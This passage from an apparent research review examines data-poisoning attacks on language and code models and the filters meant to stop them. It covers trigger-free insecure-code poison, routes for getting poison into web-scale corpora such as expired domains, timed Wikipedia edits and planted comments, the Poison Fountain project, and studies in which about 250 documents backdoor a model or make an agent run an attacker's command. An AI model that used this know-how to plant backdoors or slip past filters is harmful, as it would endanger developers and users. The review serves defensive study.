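Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep on 1,200 examples, of which between 0% and 20% were poisoned. The training data paired descriptions of programming tasks with code. The poison kept the descriptions but replaced secure solutions with insecure ones that did the same job, so no special word or pattern acted as a trigger. It came from an earlier attack that had dropped triggers partly for stealth, but nobody had adapted the poison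 to Semgrep's rules or the rules to the poison.

Semgrep did best, with a recall of about 60% at every level of poisoning, but it also flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples when all of them were clean. With 60 poisoned examples, it found 35 and raised 80 false alarms. With 240 insecure solutions in place of secure ones, the false alarms fell to 38, which suggests that Semgrep had been flagging more than a fifth of the secure solutions they replaced. It seems to respond partly to the kind of task, since code that handles passwords or database queries can look flawed even when it is safe.

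The older filters did worse. Spectral signatures found at most 28% of the poison in any of the three models tested, all small by current standards. One version of activation clustering flagged about 61% of a dataset that contained no poison. Both methods relied on triggers to make poisoned examples resemble one another, but these examples had no triggers.

A recall of 60% against undisguised poison is a poor starting point, because an attacker can offset it by planting two and a half times as many examples. Improta still recommends static analysis as a first stage because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on any particular model. That seems right, provided that developers look more closely at what it flags and don't take a clean report as evidence of clean data.

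### Looking for what repeats

Two filters from 2025 instead search the whole dataset for unusual recurring patterns, so they don't require a description of what a flaw looks like.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, start from the observation that code written by people is repetitive and easy to predict, and a planted trigger usually isn't. Their filter, KillBadCode, trains a very simple language model on a few clean samples. The model predicts each token (a word or symbol of code) from the few before it. Its perplexity on a piece of code, written *PP* below, is higher the worse it predicts that code. If deleting a token lowers the perplexity, the token was out of place. KillBadCode adds up this improvement over every snippet *c* that contains the token *t*:

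score(*t*) = Σ [ *PP*(*c*) − *PP*(*c* without *t*) ]

The method flags the tokens with the highest totals as likely parts of a trigger and removes every snippet that contains them. It works because it sums over the whole dataset, so a trigger that appears in hundreds of files gets a much higher total than an odd token in one file. An earlier filter for ordinary text judged each token within a single example. When Sun and colleagues applied that filter to code, it raised many false alarms, because honest programmers also write odd lines.

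Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on five poisoning strategies from three published attacks, across four programming tasks. In these 20 scenarios, it averaged 100% recall and an 8.3% false-positive rate. All the attacks were older than the filter, and none had been designed to look natural to a code model.

The other filter, *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), removes hidden marks from code datasets. Some dataset owners plant pairs of patterns in their data to detect models trained on it without permission, since such a model will complete one pattern with the other. Technically this is a backdoor, although its purpose is to protect property, and in the paper the "attacker" is the person doing the filtering. DeCoMa replaces specific names, numbers and expressions in the code with general placeholders, counts which patterns occur together, and compares the counts with those from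 a few clean samples. It then deletes every example that contains an unexpectedly common pair.

DeCoMa's recall was 100% in all 14 scenarios, which included two methods originally published as backdoor attacks, and it could find marks when as little as 0.1% of the data carried them. Spectral signatures and activation clustering had failed on one of these marks because marked and unmarked examples had nearly the same representations. DeCoMa succeeded by examining the dataset directly. But its designers, too, built their detector after the marks existed, and they knew what sort of marks earlier researchers had used.

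### When nothing repeats

Both filters had perfect recall on older poison, as activation clustering once did on film reviews. About a year later, *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a poison with no trigger for KillBadCode to find and no fixed pair for DeCoMa to count. Some of the researchers had worked on those filters. The poison is again meant for dataset owners, this time to make unauthorised training pointless. It adds harmless fragments of real code, which vary from file to file. The programs still run correctly, but a model trained on them gets worse at programming.

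With 10% of the data poisoned, KillBadCode's recall fell to 41% and DeCoMa's to 54%. After filtering, poison still made up 7.9% and 8.2% of the remaining data, respectively. Since KillBadCode removed 41% of the poison, it must also have removed roughly a quarter of the clean examples to leave a share that high. By the same calculation, DeCoMa removed more than 40% of the clean examples, so its recall was only a little better than that of deleting the same number of examples at random.

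Filtering the poisoned data did not prevent damage to the model. A model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 31% of a set of programming problems before fine-tuning, 38% after fine-tuning on clean code, and 20% after fine-tuning on code with 10% poison. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data still did worse than the model without fine-tuning.

*Train in Vain* also tested other types of filter. CodeQL gave about the same results on poisoned code as on clean code, as expected, because the fragments are not security flaws. Two language models rewrote 500 poisoned samples to clean them, with accuracies of 7% and 6%. Even with labelled examples of the poison to train on, a classifier flagged all the clean code in the test.

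That last result may reflect a fault in the training as much as the poison, since a classifier that flags everything has learned nothing useful. *Train in Vain* itself says that the result doesn't make the poison undetectable and that there is no proof it can't be removed. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on Java code. This poison also only has to make the model worse, which is much easier than planting a backdoor, and a developer who tests the model will see that something is wrong. The evidence against the two filters is still strong, because their perfect scores depended on the poison being repetitive.

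### Scanning the output instead

Instead of filtering the training data, a company could scan each suggestion as the model produces it and block those that contain a security flaw. A scanner would be useful even without an attacker, since models also write insecure code on their own. In the TrojanPuzzle study, the smaller model suggested one of the four flaws for 12.5% of the test programs before any poisoning.

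Scanning the model's suggestions works well against the older attacks. TrojanPuzzle hides the flaw in the training data, but the model has to write it out in full for the programmer, which makes it visible to a scanner. When Yan and colleagues scanned the suggestions produced by open poison and by both of Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks, they found that scanners and GPT-4 could detect all the insecure ones. They designed CodeBreaker to evade this defence as well as filtering. A model trained on disguised flaws suggests flaws with the same disguise, so a scanner that missed them in the training data also misses them in the suggestions.

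Developers who download a finished model never see its training data, so they can only check its output. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. A particular formatting style in the programmer's own code triggers the model to write vulnerable code. In the best case for the attacker, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote vulnerable code for 95% of the test prompts in the trigger style and 3% of the others. On a general sample of real programs, the figures for the same flaw were 47% and 1%.

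The attacker moved last in this study, but it also controlled the training, so the defences tested were not training-data filters. Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. Further fine-tuning on secure code and a method designed to remove backdoors reduced the attack's success rate only modestly for most flaws. *Poison with Style* also reports that the attack withstands output scanning, based on tests with the scanner CodeShield. However, the study counts a completion as vulnerable when CodeQL finds the flaw in it, so a user running CodeQL with the same rules would have caught every success in its figures. The attack looks dangerous to people who use a weaker scanner or none, but the study gives little reason to doubt CodeQL.

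Aghakhani and colleagues object more broadly to relying on output scans, because an attacker may want something other than insecure code. A cloud company, for example, could plant training examples that lead a model to recommend the company's libraries over its rivals'. The resulting code would be secure, and no scanner has a rule against it. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that developers need defences against poisoning itself.

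The example shows that scanning the output can't replace such defences, but it is equally strong evidence against using static analysis to filter training data. A scanner that doesn't flag a rival's library in the model's output won't flag it in the training data either. Once the attacker stops relying on insecure code, the filter no longer has the independent definition of harm that made code look easy to protect, and the cloud company is in the same position as the nutmeg merchant.

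Filters that look for repeated patterns might detect a sudden link between a common task and one company's product, but they would also detect that link if the product had simply become popular. Models can also acquire backdoors that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) calls these natural backdoors and found that existing defences, including activation clustering and KillBadCode, did not consistently reduce them across tasks and models. A developer who wants to remove examples planted to promote a product would need to know who wrote them and why, and the code doesn't record that.

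## What gets from the open web into a pretraining corpus

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, but a real attacker has to get it there from outside. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied only whether an outsider could do this, not what the poison does to a model. They found that it can happen when a web page changes after somebody has checked it, or when somebody copies the page for the dataset before the checkers get to it.

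### Pages that change, and copies made too early

To save storage and avoid trouble over copyright and privacy, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things.

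At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domain names. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its sites had already lapsed by the day it came out, when $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. The researchers also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, which made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

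The other weakness is that training sets use periodic copies of Wikipedia, which were made on a predictable schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before an article was copied would stay in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removed it from the live site minutes later. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered the copies of 6.5% of English articles this way. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. They expect bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

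"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes cryptographic hashes as a defense against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same code. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each address, and the download software discards any picture that doesn't match. Unlike the code and image filters in the previous sections, a hash check doesn't depend on what poison looks like, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing about it. Its recall is 100% on pictures that changed after the maintainer recorded their hashes.

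Hash checking, however, has a very high false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A developer who required a match would have discarded 62% of the available images, most of which had presumably been resized or re-encoded by honest site owners. Looser fingerprints tolerate such changes, but attackers can make a poisoned image that matches one, so a match no longer guarantees that the image hasn't been tampered with.

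Maintainers of six datasets added hashes. Carlini and colleagues added hash checking as an option in the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they saw. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggests copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. It estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The delay would help less with little-read articles and with edits subtle enough for a human reader to accept.

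These remedies all depend on someone having a trustworthy version of the data. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash, which doesn't help if the file was already poisoned. Common Crawl has no editors and no trusted earlier copy to compare with, and honest web pages change constantly. Carlini and colleagues considered accepting only material that appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to poison more sites, but they left the details to others. This is a large gap, because Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the documents in the corpus used to train Olmo 3, while Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1%.

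### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues took up the Common Crawl case. Their attacker owns no websites and simply posts comments on other people's. They estimate the chance that such a comment ends up in the training data by multiplying three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

*P*(included) = *P*(the page takes comments) × *P*(the comment reaches the extracted text) × *P*(the page survives curation)

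To estimate the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They simulated the attack to estimate the other two, because posting on real sites could have harmed the people who run and read them. They replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted ones averaging about 37 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Olmo 3. The planted comment reached the extracted text in 71.9% of cases. Basic rules about length, symbols and repetition then kept 28.8% of the pages, the tests for English kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, so curation as a whole kept 5.5%. Multiplying the three factors (3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%) gives about 0.13%.

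To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that planted a backdoor in an earlier experiment, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages picked at random. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage this. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that total, so the number of attempts needed is a better guide to the danger.

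The estimate could be off in either direction. A page that shows comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate count of comment pages, only about 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account, and counting only those would lower the overall figure to about 0.03%. Spam filters and human moderators would lower it further, but saved pages don't show by how much. However, attackers needn't pick pages at random, because anyone can see whether a page has comments. The 3.4% therefore measures how much of the web is open to this attack and is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. The last factor comes from a single pipeline, and commercial developers' crawlers and filters may differ from it.

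### Good text and safe text

Curation removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of page with its natural comments left in place. Graf and colleagues conclude that planting the comments had no significant effect on whether a page survived. As a poison filter, curation would have a recall of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 92.8%, which is hardly better than deleting pages at random.

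The filters score whole documents, and a planted comment of 37 words barely changes the score of a long page, so the comment is mostly kept or removed along with the page. Even a quality filter that scored each comment separately would measure the wrong property, because poisoned text can be well written.

Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the public filters, so they tested whether tailoring the planted text to those filters helped. It brought no significant gain. This is only weakly reassuring, because the untailored comments already survived nearly as often as natural ones, which left little to gain. Knowing a filter is also most useful when it is designed to catch planted text, and these filters weren't.

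They also warn that attackers may target languages with little text online, where a modest number of planted pages makes up a larger share of what a developer can collect. Carlini and colleagues' Wikipedia figures are consistent with this.

### What the pipeline did stop

Advertisements failed completely as a way in. Like comments, they let outsiders put words on pages they don't own, and an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements at all. Almost 93% of the slots were empty containers, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When they visited 10,000 pages with software that did, most advertisements appeared inside separate frames whose contents never became part of the page's text. The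 few slots that did contain text held automatic topic links or stray code, and nothing an advertiser had written. (Sponsored articles, which a site publishes as its own pages, were outside the test.)

Advertising networks use these frames to separate advertisements from the rest of the page, and nobody designed them to protect training data. They still protect it, even against an attacker who knows about them, because better wording can't move an advertisement into the page's text. Graf and colleagues suggest deliberately doing something similar for comments. Extraction software could remove comments or send them through stricter filters, and developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post. These measures would lose some useful discussion, such as readers' corrections to a recipe.

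Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, to improve quality. This rewriting was partly effective against poisoning when Graf and colleagues tested it. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

| What the poison contained | Share of documents in which it survived rewriting |
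|---|---|
| Strings of garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Questions repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answers paired with a trigger | 70.0% for the answers, 6.7% for the trigger |
| Claims that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

The rewriter removed text that depended on exact wording or looked like a mistake, and mostly kept text with an ordinary meaning. A good paraphrase keeps a page's honest claims, and the model could not tell those from planted ones. In the third row, losing the trigger would probably break the backdoor, but the unsafe answers would still be in the training data. Rewriting therefore offers real protection against crude poison, but much less against someone who wants a model to believe that one carmaker is better than another. Partly for that reason, Graf and colleagues chose claims of this kind for their own training experiments.

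### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, the news site Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a public project to corrupt AI training data. On its website, the project calls AI a threat to humanity and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It supplies a practically endless stream of faulty material, including code with logic errors, for website owners to place where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. An unnamed insider told The Register, which first reported the story, that the members work for major American AI companies, and argued that AI is already too widespread for regulation to work. Futurism noted that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or how easily developers could filter the material out.

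Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 68%, such as a false fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. They found no defects in the rest, although the responses were meant to be poison.

A little of Poison Fountain's output has reached Common Crawl. The crawls from January to June 2026 contain 14 documents from the service itself, and none from the one independent site that Zhang and colleagues knew to be passing its output on. Commercial crawlers may have collected more, but the companies that run them don't publish what they fetch or store. Text of this kind can also get from Common Crawl into a pretraining dataset. In FineWeb, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, Zhang and colleagues found one page of nonsense from Nepenthes,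 an older tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, among more than 443 million documents. They couldn't look for Poison Fountain's output there because FineWeb's data stop in mid-2025, before Poison Fountain began.

To see whether curation would remove the material, they rebuilt four public pipelines, three for text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and one for code (StarCoder2). The next table compares their results with those for planted comments.

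| Poison | Pipeline | Poison removed | Clean material removed | Clean material used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted comments | Olmo 3 | 94.5% | 92.8% | Pages with natural comments |
| Poison Fountain code | StarCoder2 | 6.4% | 5.0% | Unfiltered code from GitHub |
| Poison Fountain text | FineWeb | 87.0% | 99.7% | Real technical documentation |
| Poison Fountain text | C4 | 49.2% | 44.7% | Real technical documentation |
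| Poison Fountain text | DCLM | 99.9% | 99.8% | Real technical documentation |

The pipelines removed between 6% and almost 100% of the poison, but those that removed more poison also tended to remove more clean text, so a high removal rate doesn't by itself show that a pipeline is good at catching poison. Most of Poison Fountain's text is written like technical documentation, and a rule that requires most words in a document to contain a letter accounted for most of the removals. Real documentation, full of numbers and symbols, broke that rule even more often, so the FineWeb pipeline removed a larger share of it than of the poison.

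StarCoder2's filtering rules barely changed the share of audited files that were defective, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after. The rules check a file's form, and Poison Fountain's code is nearly always valid in form. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so this result matters only if somebody puts the material there. Trained quality classifiers did no better. DCLM's classifier, used alone, accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

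Zhang and colleagues then ran three published attacks through the filters, including TrojanPuzzle, a code attack that leaves out part of the text that would reveal it. Unlike Poison Fountain, these attacks were known to change a model's behaviour. The filters kept poisoned examples at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for their clean originals, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

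None of this shows that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on its output and tested no company's private pipeline. Fourteen documents seem very unlikely to make a model worse in general, which probably takes far more data than planting one backdoor. The poison in *Train in Vain*, which was also meant to make a model worse in general, made up 10% of the training set. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, says that poisoning a commercial system is hard because AI companies filter, clean and review their data, but it gives no figures. The companies' private checks may make poisoning hard, but the public pipelines give no reason to think that ordinary quality filtering does.

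In June 2026, AI-written results on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributed the error partly to the tool confusing its sources and partly to a different group of activists, who had been spreading a similar story about the vice president on Reddit. A search tool of this kind reads web pages when it answers, so a false story can reach it without being in any training data. We can therefore learn very little from this incident about whether text from such campaigns survives into a pretraining corpus.

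Zhang and colleagues recommend checking content directly, by testing whether programs work and whether factual claims are true. These checks test what matters, but they take far more work than counting symbols, and it isn't yet clear that language models can do that work reliably. When six models looked for the same defects as the human checkers, their agreement with the humans ranged from slight to moderate, while the humans agreed with one another almost perfectly.

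Their other suggestion is to watch the forums where activists announce their tools and treat the addresses posted there as a warning. This would have covered every service in their main count of captured pages, because they had found those services through Reddit. Blocking an address also keeps working when the material served there changes. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June, and a filter trained to recognise the output of one version may miss the next. But Poison Fountain is meant to reach crawlers through other people's websites, and their owners have no need to announce that they have joined.

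## How much poison a pretraining filter can afford to miss

A filter that misses some poison can still prevent the attack if too little gets through for the model to learn the planted behaviour. Researchers have tried to measure how much poison that takes by pretraining language models from scratch on data they poisoned themselves. The amount depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

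### What survives post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in pretraining data still works after a developer has turned the model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained each model on clean data. In the main runs, 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poison.

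The researchers tried to plant four behaviours, in separate models. Three had a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt back (which could expose a company's private instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, was a lasting preference for one product over its rival, or a belief in a false comparison, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

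Every poisoned behavior survived except compliance with harmful requests. Some models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger but otherwise wrote as normally as clean models. Models poisoned to repeat their prompts leaked more text than clean models did under an existing prompt-stealing attack, except at the smallest model size. The false beliefs and product preferences also appeared in answers to questions that weren't in the poisoned data.

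Safety training seemed to have overwritten the fourth behaviour, but models given the trigger often became incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, weren't capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently. A more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

Most of the behaviours were tested only with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The gibberish attack was also tested with less. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

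They argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the data. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the tokens in this dataset, so the attacker could control about 0.27% of the tokens. The argument is much weaker for the newer Olmo 3 corpus, where Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the documents. The same calculation, using documents instead of tokens, gives less than 0.01%.

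### The 250-document result

Percentages also make attacks on large models look harder than they may be, because developers train larger models on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the model size and the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing time efficiently. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, including three runs of every combination and extra runs of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data.

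At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The planted behaviour was very simple, because the model only had to produce random text after the trigger, without understanding a request or choosing an action. The researchers picked gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they didn't post-train these models. The result therefore shows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a base model (one that has only been pretrained), but not that the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant. The earlier study suggests that a gibberish backdoor can survive post-training, but the smallest amount of poison for which this was clear had more than twice as many tokens as the 250 documents.

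Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, planting a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A short round of post-training that taught the model to answer German questions in English cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. That training directly targeted the unwanted behaviour, so the result is reassuring mainly when the developer can guess what the attacker wants.

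The number needed also changes with the training settings. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in the same way, they cut the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model. At a sixteenth of the original rate, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. At least one other published attack depends on the percentage of poisoned data instead of the number of poisoned examples. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. 250 is therefore best read as a rough estimate for an easy target.

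### The defender's arithmetic

Suppose *N* poisoned documents reach a filter with recall *R*. The filter lets *N* × (1 − *R*) of them through. If the attack needs *n* documents, the filter stops it only if

*R* > 1 − *n*/*N*

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a behaviour and 10,000 reach the filter, its recall must exceed 97.5%. The next table gives the required recall for other cases, including a behaviour that takes ten times as much poison to plant.

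| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall needed if 250 are enough | Recall needed if 2,500 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 75% | no filter needed |
| 10,000 | above 97.5% | above 75% |
| 100,000 | above 99.75% | above 97.5% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.975% | above 99.75% |

Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, but they tested nothing in between, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. A cautious developer would therefore aim to let through no more than 100, and cutting 10,000 poisoned documents to 100 takes a recall of 99%.

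Published figures for some filters are of this order. *TraceGuard* had a mean recall of 98.4% across 19 poisoned multimodal datasets, and at that rate it would miss 160 of 10,000 poisoned documents. But an attacker would use one kind of poison, so the filter's recall on that kind matters more than its mean. Its recall never fell below 90%, and at 90% it would miss 1,000 documents. These results come from multimodal data, so they don't show how well such a filter would do on web pages.

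Even a filter that misses too much poison makes the attack harder. At 97.5% recall, the attacker must get 40 times as many poisoned documents to the filter for the same number to get through. An attacker who plants comments on random web pages would have to try about 7.6 million pages instead of about 190,000, assuming Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion.

A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% also flags 10 million clean documents in a corpus of a billion. If 10,000 documents are poisoned and the filter catches nearly all of them, only about one flagged document in a thousand is poison. Checking the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, so in practice the developer has to delete them unread.

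Developers can tolerate losing 1% of the corpus, because they already discard far more than that to improve quality. The loss matters more if it is concentrated in one subject. For example, a poison filter that flags computer commands might delete much of the technical documentation from which a model learns to use a computer. If the losses are spread evenly, a developer could set a much stricter threshold and discard well over 1%. The harder problem is that the developer still doesn't know the filter's recall on the real data.

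### Planting an action

A model that acts on a user's computer can do much more damage than one that only produces gibberish. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public web dataset, with up to 0.1% poison. They then used only clean post-training data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The poison was meant to make the agent respond to the trigger by running a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

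One trigger was a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows results at 0.1% poison after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Natural trigger: at least one success in 32 tries (range over runs) | Natural trigger: success on a single try | Rare trigger: at least one success in 32 tries |
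|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a sensible measure of the attacker's chances, but the single-try figures are the right measure of the risk in a single request.

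Post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the natural trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the stage in which it learned to imitate good answers. The earlier rate was probably lower because the base model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands. Later stages barely changed the rate. The poisoned models did ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones and almost never ran the attacker's command without the trigger.

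Smaller amounts of poison worked much less often. Hu and colleagues tested each amount in one run on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger. The success rate was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. With 2,500 documents, the attack worked on about 14 of 1,000 prompts when the agent had 32 tries at each, and 0.07% of the time on a single try. With 250 documents, it never worked in five runs across the three model sizes.

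This conflicts less with the 250-document result than it seems to, because the documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, and Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680, so 2,500 of the short documents are comparable to 250 of the long ones, at about half a million tokens per set. The long documents reliably planted gibberish in base models, but the short ones made a finished agent run the command for only 1.4% of prompts. An action that has to survive post-training seems to need a lot more poison than gibberish in a base model.

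### What nobody filtered

Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it and ran no filter themselves, so the poison never faced even ordinary curation. They infer that filters would need near-perfect recall from the small amount of poison and from Souly and colleagues' finding. They also argue that the more effective of their two poison designs would be harder to detect. In the largest model with the natural trigger, that design was 92.7% effective, against 3.2% for the other, but they didn't measure how hard it was to detect.

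Their own results suggest that an imperfect filter could help a good deal. At 200 tokens per document, 0.1% poison is about half a million documents. A filter with 90% recall would reduce that to 0.01%, or about 50,000 documents. In the runs with the rare trigger, the result was 20.0% at the higher level and 0.8% at the lower. Single runs are weak evidence, though, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus reached 20.8%. For the natural trigger, which is more dangerous, Hu and colleagues tested the largest model with half a million documents and with 250, but with nothing in between, so nobody knows how far a filter with 90% recall would reduce the 92.7%.

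The other two studies didn't test filters on their poison either. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect the poison for prompt repetition and false beliefs to get past most filters because it uses ordinary English, but they think a filter for hard-to-predict text might catch the gibberish. Graf and colleagues' rewriting test partly supports them. Rewriting kept most product claims but so few garbled strings that 10,000 documents of gibberish would shrink to about 120. Producing gibberish, which takes only 250 documents to teach, is therefore also one of the easiest behaviours to filter out, at least when the attacker hasn't tried to disguise the poison. Ordinary curation protects much less, since the Poison Fountain researchers found that it kept poison from three older attacks about as often as clean text.

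Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must write the poison before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. This helps a developer who knows what to look for, or who learns of an attack later and can search for it. It helps much less against an unknown attack, when the few poisoned documents are mixed in with 10 million false alarms. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

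### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that larger models were less vulnerable after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to imitate good answers. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned with text that favoured one company over its rival, using three pairs of companies, and tested which company each model favoured on statements that weren't in the poison. The table shows how far 0.1% poison shifted the models towards the attacker's choice, compared with clean models of the same size.

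| Model size | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

All the base models learned the preference about equally well, but after instruction tuning the smallest kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test statements for each pair of companies, the difference between the last two rows probably means little. The overall decline is harder to dismiss, especially since the largest model saw about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Graf and colleagues kept the percentage of poison fixed and gave larger models more text.

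Model size alone can't explain the disagreement, because the two studies overlap between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. They differ in several other ways:

- Hu and colleagues planted a specific action with a trigger, while Graf and colleagues planted a general preference without one. Clean post-training data don't contain the trigger, so they may leave the action alone while changing how the model answers ordinary questions.
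- Hu and colleagues' post-training taught the models to type commands, which gave the planted action an occasion to appear. Graf and colleagues used chat and safety data.
- Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens in the main runs. The smallest therefore had about 170 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, so the models differed in how thoroughly they were trained as well as in size.
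- One study counts any success in 32 tries and the other measures a shift in preference, so a percentage from one can't be set against a percentage from the other.

The difference between a triggered action and a general preference seems the most likely explanation, but no experiment has varied only that difference. It also can't be the full explanation. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, although they used different post-training data. In their experiments, only prompt repetition became clearly more effective in larger models, and they call the effect of size an open question.

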